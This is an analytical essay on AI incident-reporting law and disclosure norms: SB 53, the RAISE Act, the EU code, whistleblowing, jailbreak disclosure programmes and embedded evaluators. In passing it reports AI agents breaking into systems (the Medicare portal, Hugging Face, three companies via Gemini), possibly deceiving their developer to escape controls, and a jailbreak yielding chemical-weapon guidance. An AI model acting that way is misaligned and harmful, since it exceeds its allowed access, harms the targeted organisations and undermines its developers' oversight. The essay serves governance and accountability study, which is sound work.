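Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, but with independent audits of compliance added. The audits could matter more than a shorter reporting deadline, because an auditor who reads a company's internal records may find an incident the company never reported.

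### What developers don't have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
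- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

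Most of the misuse that developers describe in their threat reports falls far short of this threshold. The Cambodian romance scams don't qualify, and neither does the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, unless it did far more damage than Anthropic reported. Even the theft of a model's weights doesn't qualify if nobody gets hurt, although it could give a criminal every capability the developer has withheld.

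The Tumbler Ridge shooting wouldn't have qualified either, because it had fewer than 50 victims and ChatGPT had done none of the three things on the list. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, though it may seem written for such a user. OpenAI's decision not to call the police would therefore have broken neither deadline.

The definition covers only a small part of the harm that developers' own models cause. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it entered the Australian Medicare portal, so the third category doesn't apply. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth category if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability.

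New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so ordinary misuse will probably fall outside its law too. The EU's definition is wider and includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a scam that takes one pensioner's savings might still not count as serious harm to property. The developer would also have to judge whether its model had led to the loss.

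The result depends heavily on the definition. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its agent has escaped its control and entered a hospital's computers.

| Reporting deadline | The agent disables the records system and a patient is injured | The agent copies patients' records and nobody is injured |
|---|---|---|
| California | 16 March | No report |
| New York | 4 March | Probably no report |
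| EU code | 3 March if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise 16 March | Perhaps 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn the hospital in either case, though data-protection laws may. The state would learn about an injured patient within 15 days, but the hospital might still be using a computer the agent had entered.

Discovering a dangerous capability in a test isn't an incident under any of these laws, so it is disclosed, if at all, through other documents. By the time it releases a model, a large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. For models it uses internally, the developer sends the state a confidential summary every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. New York's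 regulator has set quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Confidential reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. The exemption exists because the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, according to the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If there were only three incidents in a year, readers might learn little more than that number.

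*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) also describes the safety reports that states receive as confidential, and suggests that states share them through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials in a state with no law of its own, but not customers or possible victims.

Confidentiality makes sense in the first weeks, for the same reasons that software researchers keep an unrepaired flaw private. But California's exemption has no end date, unlike the period for which Project Zero keeps a flaw private. A better law would require the state to publish each report after a fixed period, with the dangerous details removed, unless an official explained in writing why it should stay secret.

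SB 53 has a better rule for redacting public documents. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit threat reports, and following it would have addressed some of the complaints about Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

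### Who can punish a developer

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A victim can't, and a rival or campaign group can only complain, which may not lead to a suit. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face it, which would have revenue of just over $500 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3%.

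SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model (one above the 10²⁶ threshold) to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

New York's Attorney General can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report, as the New York Law Journal (2025) described when the governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act. In November 2026 the Attorney General's office announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws. Developers don't need a licence, so neither state can revoke one.

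Prosecutors also have to find out that a developer has broken the law, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. SB 53 tries to solve this by protecting employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer in another department, or an employee who goes to a newspaper, has to rely on other laws.

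### False and misleading statements

A duty to tell the truth applies to what a developer chooses to publish, so it can cover statements about incidents that no law requires the developer to report. Suppose a developer advertises that it tells the police about every credible threat within a day, but it actually tells them about one in ten. Whether the developer has broken a law depends on who relied on the statement and what it concerned.

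SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The advertisement about the police would probably be lawful under SB 53, because most threats to shoot or stab someone aren't catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

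The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has wider scope. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against deceptive commercial practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager could well care whether the company calls the police, so the advertisement might qualify. An exaggerated account of a spy's hacking methods probably wouldn't, because few customers would choose a product because of it.

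The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order restricting the company's conduct, then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises by accepting such an order. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. The process is slow, but the eventual penalty can be thousands of times larger than California's maximum.

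Securities law protects people who buy shares. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and statements that mislead because of what they leave out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A stricter rule applies when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do. It covers the registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors. Investors who sue the company over a material falsehood in that document don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

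A developer that warns investors its agents "could" break into other companies' systems, when they already have, may have told a half-truth. But silence generally doesn't violate Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a pure omission, which doesn't make any other statement misleading, can't support a claim under the part of the rule that covers misstatements. A developer that has said nothing publicly about its agents' break-ins is therefore safer under this rule than one that has published a partial list.

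Laws against false statements can discourage disclosure, because a lawyer can later call a company's account of an incident misleading, but usually can't if the company never mentioned the incident. SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith reduces this problem, and other laws that punish false safety statements should have one too. Reporting duties also help, because a company that has to report an incident gains less by hiding it.

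### Defamation

The laws described so far do little for someone a developer wrongly accuses. In the United States, that person can sue for defamation if the developer published a false statement of fact about them that damaged their reputation. A private individual generally has to show that the developer was at least negligent, for example because its staff didn't check whose payment card they had traced. A public figure has to show that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. English law is more favorable to claimants in one respect, because the defendant has to prove that the accusation was true, though the claimant must first show serious harm.

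Cautious wording gives a developer only limited protection. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it if it implies a false fact. If the developer in the hotel-review example had written "we think Brightwater Reach ran this fraud" without saying why, readers would have assumed it had good evidence. It would be safer and fairer to describe the payment evidence and its limits, because readers can then see what the opinion is based on.

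A lawsuit can give the accused access to the logs, which no developer offers. Each side in an American civil case can require the other to hand over relevant evidence, and that could help an innocent agency a great deal. But suing is expensive, draws attention to the accusation, and requires the accused to hand over records too. A freelance programmer abroad will rarely try. A large company could afford to sue, but a Chinese AI company that had copied Claude would not want to show its files to Anthropic's lawyers.

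Defamation law also covers less than the rule for prosecutors. Rule 3.8(f) restrains a prosecutor from making needlessly damaging remarks even if they are true, whereas truth is a defence to defamation. Defamation law would therefore give the agency's owner no remedy for the developer's remark about his depression, though privacy law might. The law covers only part of the last of the four questions that a developer can take from the prosecutors' rules, because it penalises false condemnation but leaves the company to decide whether true condemnation is needed.

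### How a published promise becomes binding

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now every large frontier developer must publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it feared that competition would otherwise tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that such commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly".

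A developer can still abandon a promise in its framework, but it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. A developer can also promise little in the first place. If its framework commits it only to "appropriate" disclosure, the Attorney General will find a violation hard to prove.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their frontier frameworks, but not every promise they make in a blog post or letter. OpenAI put its targets of six and 12 business days for reporting misbehaviour by its models in a separate document, so missing them probably wouldn't violate SB 53. The FTC might treat a firm promise as deceptive if the company routinely ignored it, but OpenAI said only that it "aims" to meet these targets. Developers that want outsiders to believe their promises about disclosure could put them in the framework,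 with deadlines, and accept the risk of a fine.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI turned legal duties into a procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the European code. It made OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the code.

A company handles an incident in three stages. First, it learns of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press, and staff follow an internal plan to decide whether it is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Second, a response team contains the harm and investigates the cause, scope and impact. Third, the company works out whether any law requires a report and whether it should tell anyone else, for instance under a voluntary commitment. If a report is due, staff collect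 the information and send it to the authorities by the deadline.

The internal plan sensibly defines incidents more broadly than the law does, because staff who looked only for critical safety incidents would discard the early signs of one. Its last stage also allows for warning victims when no law requires it.

The framework doesn't say who decides whether an incident is reportable, or how soon. It describes reporting last and draws on information from "the investigation and remediation phase". That order may work for California's 15-day deadline, but it is risky for New York's 72 hours and the European code's two-day limit, which can run out long before anyone has found a root cause. Someone should ask about legal deadlines at the first stage, as soon as there is specific evidence of harm, and record the time and the answer. The framework also sets no deadline for warning an affected organisation,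 which is where OpenAI failed in the Medicare case.

OpenAI keeps a second document, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation appeals to a company's lawyers because they can put the minimum in the document the state enforces and more ambitious promises in the other. It may not work, because SB 53 defines a frontier framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that the Preparedness Framework fits that definition.

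### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was an early test of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first to reach the "high" level of cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

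OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and said they were not ambiguous.

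The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led international benchmarks for it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and was relying on substitute measures. This honest admission weakens its defence, because when a company can't yet measure the ability that triggers a safeguard, the cautious course is to apply the safeguard.

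The timing of the clarification is also a problem, because OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the same document that reported the model's compliance with it. Even if OpenAI had always intended that meaning, outsiders could not tell the explanation from a change of mind. A developer that finds an ambiguity should correct the framework before a release depends on it. If the correction materially changes the framework, SB 53 requires the developer to publish and justify it anyway.

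The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so there will be no ruling under the law on who was right unless the Attorney General acts. A complaint to a bar authority may also end without a public decision, but an independent body is at least responsible for reviewing it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

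### The dispute over federal law

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one or abolish them. The main legal question is preemption, the power of a federal law to override state law.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. It also describes a July 2026 proposal in which the FTC says federal rules already override some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. None of these measures is a statute, so companies would be unwise to stop preparing their reports.

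On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, developers would report critical safety incidents to the US Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays Politico's report, adds that the bill would override state and local rules on incident reporting, outside audits and public disclosure of risks. The law firm Baker Botts also says, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that the bill would override some state laws in all three areas. So states could no longer require their own reports of critical incidents, but developers would still have to report them to the Commerce Department.

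Much of the criticism concerned a different part of the draft, which let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, and only with a judge's approval. Mother Jones objected in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that the government would be unable to act against a model that might kill only a few people. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but a high threshold is easier to defend for banning a product than for requiring a report, because reporting much smaller incidents would be little burden to anyone.

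Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals it had published in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company emphasised that developers would have to test their models, be open about the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had also asked Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Critics, however, doubted that its draft met this standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than what other laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

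In a fuller reply, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that preemption should be narrow, but that a common federal standard makes sense for incident reporting and for public disclosure of tests. He said the draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would preserve liability under state common law, and that Anthropic would revise the section on preemption. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as a condition for overriding states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promised revision on 20 October.

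Cimino's promise to revise doesn't settle the question of incident reports, because he defended a common standard for them. The case for common rules between countries also applies to American states. But the value of a single report depends on what it contains and who reads it. If the Commerce Department kept the report confidential and did nothing, no state could step in, and Anthropic would be among the companies that benefited.

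The FRONTIER Act began with a similar limit. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in July 2026 with a clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text. Her version would also widen the duty to report incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, which makes a floor more likely when the new Congress meets in January.

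Industry groups would prefer a ceiling, or at least a single rule. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent requirements weigh most on small businesses. His argument is weaker for incident reports than for AI laws in general, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only companies that train enormous models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposal to override state laws for three years.

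A floor is hard to apply when it isn't clear which law is more protective. Suppose Congress allowed ten days for a report, compared with New York's 72 hours, but covered many more kinds of incident. A company could argue in court that it needed to obey only the federal law because that law was broader. Congress could avoid this by requiring the laws to be compared one requirement at a time, so that New York's deadline still applied to the incidents its law covers.

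SB 53 gives California a way to reduce duplicate reporting while keeping its power to require reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules, and breaking them counts as a breach of California law. If the federal rules later become weaker than the state's, the office must withdraw the designation.

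## How disclosure norms bind without legal sanction

AI developers follow disclosure norms, when they do, mostly because other people can impose consequences if they don't. Developers have written some rules for themselves, but outside the narrow scope of the reporting laws, nobody has to hear a complaint that a developer hid a break-in or accused someone unfairly. By contrast, a bar authority that disciplines lawyers has written rules, a complaints procedure, investigators who can demand documents, a hearing at which the lawyer can answer, and penalties.

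### How often prosecutors face discipline

The legal profession at first tried to limit publicity without penalties. In 1908 the American Bar Association adopted Canon 20, which generally condemned newspaper statements by lawyers about pending cases. State bars could not punish lawyers for ignoring it, as Krahenbuhl explains in *Advocacy in the Media* (2011). The canon remained the national standard for about sixty years. Lipman, in *Extrajudicial comments and the special responsibilities of prosecutors*, quotes the view that it at least made clear that playing to public opinion was "unseemly". In 1966 the US Supreme Court overturned Sam Sheppard's murder conviction because publicity had denied him a fair trial. Police officers, witnesses and lawyers on both sides had given stories to the press. The association then replaced the canon with a rule that bar authorities could enforce.

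Enforcement has been weak ever since. Lipman quotes a description of the present restrictions as "ambiguous, readily evaded and infrequently enforced". Krahenbuhl's main example is the trial of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois. When announcing the charges, the federal prosecutor said that Blagojevich's conduct "would make Lincoln roll over in his grave". The defence lawyers became regulars on Chicago's evening news, where potential jurors could hear their strategy, and suffered no serious consequences. Meanwhile, other lawyers said nothing at all because they weren't sure what the rule allowed, so it mainly restrained people who were already careful.

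Figures for press statements alone are hard to find, but *Preventable Error* (Ridolfi and Possley, 2010) counted prosecutors' misconduct of every kind in California. Between 1997 and 2009, courts found misconduct in 707 cases, and the State Bar publicly disciplined six prosecutors for how they handled criminal cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the bar, because judges thought most of the misconduct had not changed the verdict. Even so, California prosecutors had little reason to fear losing their licences.

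A disciplinary body's published decisions may therefore matter more than the fear of punishment, which can't be the body's main benefit. Maryland's highest court only reprimanded Douglas Gansler, but any prosecutor in the state could then read which of his remarks had broken the rule and why. AI developers have no such decisions to learn from. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, each side published its reading of the framework and nobody ruled on the dispute.

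### Deadlines that somebody else controls

A publication deadline binds a company most firmly when an outsider holds the information. A software maker that ignores Project Zero's 90-day deadline exposes its customers to attack and risks their anger, and it can't prevent this by keeping quiet, because Project Zero can publish the flaw itself.

A developer's deadline for disclosing its own incidents is much weaker. If OpenAI misses one of its targets for reporting misbehaviour by its models, outsiders may not know that a report was due. A developer could partly solve this by giving an outside body a short sealed account of each incident, with instructions to publish it on a fixed date unless that body agrees to a delay. The developer would still decide what went into the account, but it could no longer delay publication by doing nothing.

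### Researchers and journalists

Outsiders have already forced several disclosures. The Nightingale Collective found posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki, and a newspaper's questions led Google to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies. In such cases the developer loses both its reputation for openness and the chance to tell the story first, and readers wonder what else it has hidden.

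Journalists can also compare a company's promises with its behaviour. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level of its safety scale, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. This answers part of the charge, but Anthropic had also promised to describe early warning tests, and those were missing.

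The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the company had dropped the promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A reporter could discover the change because Anthropic had published both versions. SB 53 now makes such checks easier by requiring companies to publish and justify these changes.

Outsiders do much less well when the evidence never leaves the company, because a journalist then needs a source inside.

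### Staff who object or resign

Employees can see what outsiders can't, and skilled ones are hard to replace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys". He also thinks staff objections and public anger can work faster than legislation. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft federal bill. This fits his argument, though outsiders can't tell how much its employees influenced the decision.

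A company can also give staff ways to raise concerns without making them public. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first.

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. If an employee reports fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Investigators collect documents and interview people, and the employee normally gets an update within 30 days. If the employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. Under the policy, this process is meant to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and it is not a formal investigation.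 An engineer who thinks OpenAI should have warned a hospital about a break-in might therefore learn only that the right managers had decided against it.

It may also be unclear which procedure applies. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of the company's safety policies as misconduct. An investigation would often have to establish whether a violation was intentional. OpenAI should investigate formally whenever someone credibly alleges that it broke a published commitment, and determine intent last.

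The policy counts leaks to the media as misconduct. This is understandable, since an employee with a grudge could publish a user's conversations or the details of an unfixed flaw. But an employee who has tried the internal channel and the authorities without success then has no approved way to tell the public. Staff in the European Union have somewhat more protection, because the law there may cover someone who goes to the press after the company or the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the danger is imminent.

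In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which shows why staff may hesitate. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. According to Wiblin, the company gave each of them a different reason, in simultaneous meetings, and later referred to a more serious breach of trust without describing it.

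OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't discuss, but the effect on other employees is the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An anonymous reporting line is of little use to people who think their employer is looking for whoever talked. If OpenAI wants staff to talk to evaluators, it should say in advance exactly what they may share, and let someone independent of management review any dismissal that follows such a conversation.

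### Customers, governments and the reporting of jailbreaks

A large customer, such as a hospital group or a bank, may have enough bargaining power to refuse to buy a model unless the developer promises in the contract to report incidents within a fixed time. An individual subscriber does not. Customers also tend to punish developers for the incidents they have heard about. If they leave a developer that has admitted three incidents for one that has admitted none, they may be moving to the company with worse monitoring.

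Governments have more power, as both customers and regulators. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch because of what the model could do in cyber attacks. Anthropic then opened an unusually generous channel for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare that channel with Anthropic's older programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

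| | Cyber attacks (Fable 5) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts |
| Confidentiality agreement | None | Required, even for jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Public disclosure | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Unclear |
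| Payment | None | Possible bounty |

A biological weapon could kill far more people than most cyber attacks, yet the programme that covers biological weapons is the more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that developers open channels where outside pressure is strong, rather than where the risk is greatest.

The comparison covers only one company and two kinds of harm, so it can't establish this on its own. The difference could also reflect risk. Publishing a biological jailbreak may be more dangerous than publishing a software flaw, because society can't reduce its vulnerability to disease as quickly as a company can patch software. That risk justifies keeping the wording of the jailbreak and the model's answers secret. But pressure better explains two other features of the agreement, which the risk doesn't justify: a researcher needs permission to tell the public, in general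 terms, about a problem that Anthropic has already fixed, and it is unclear whether the researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Other developers offer even less. OpenAI runs a similar restricted programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on in-product tools, such as a "thumbs-down" button, which don't let a researcher explain how the jailbreak works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

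Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the matter, since both work with researchers who find jailbreaks, but their proposed remedy would also help developers. A researcher who can't report a jailbreak safely may post it on social media instead, where criminals can use it before anyone fixes it.

### Industry bodies and voluntary promises

Companies can also supervise one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has arranged for members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Members give up little by sharing, but outsiders don't know how much they share. Because the Forum depends on its members, it also has an obvious reason not to expel them.

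The chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt. The association did not publish individual members' results or punish those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other companies, using emissions data from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

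Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The companies that joined already polluted more for their size and industry, so the difference may partly reflect which companies joined. However, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with later data and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. A likely explanation is that poor performers joined to benefit from the programme's reputation, and nothing then required them to improve.

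King and Lenox could discover this only because a federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. No equivalent record exists for AI incidents. If members of the Frontier Model Forum hid more incidents than other companies did, nobody would have the data to show it.

Researchers have tried to use public documents to measure how well AI companies keep their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading companies, including promises to test models before release, report their limitations and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

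Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company with excellent security for its weights would still get a zero if it never mentioned it. This is a fair way to judge a public promise, since the public can't rely on protections it doesn't know about, and it gives companies a small reward for being open.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what 12 companies had promised in their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

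The low scores partly reflect the standard, because aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But the companies have less excuse for not adopting practices their peers already use, which would let most of them promise much more. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and copying the best practices would have raised a company's score to 75%.

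Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, which makes those commitments almost impossible to break. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework.

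### Outside evaluators inside the company

Documents will never show whether a company withheld an incident. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, speaking of "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

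Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety information because it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can study this information in confidence and publish their conclusions with as much evidence as possible. This would make them the nearest thing AI has to a bar authority's investigators, except that the company they investigate chooses them and agrees on their terms.

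Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they wanted to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, and announced on 15 October that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

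| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A narrow task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and data, and mainly pre-approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
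| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, tests and staff | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR soon tested Anthropic's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

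Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but they still matter. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when readers most want to see it for themselves. They have to trust METR's judgement instead, which is better than trusting Anthropic's because METR has no model to sell. The right to announce that something is missing is also valuable, because a company can't pass off a partial account as a full one.

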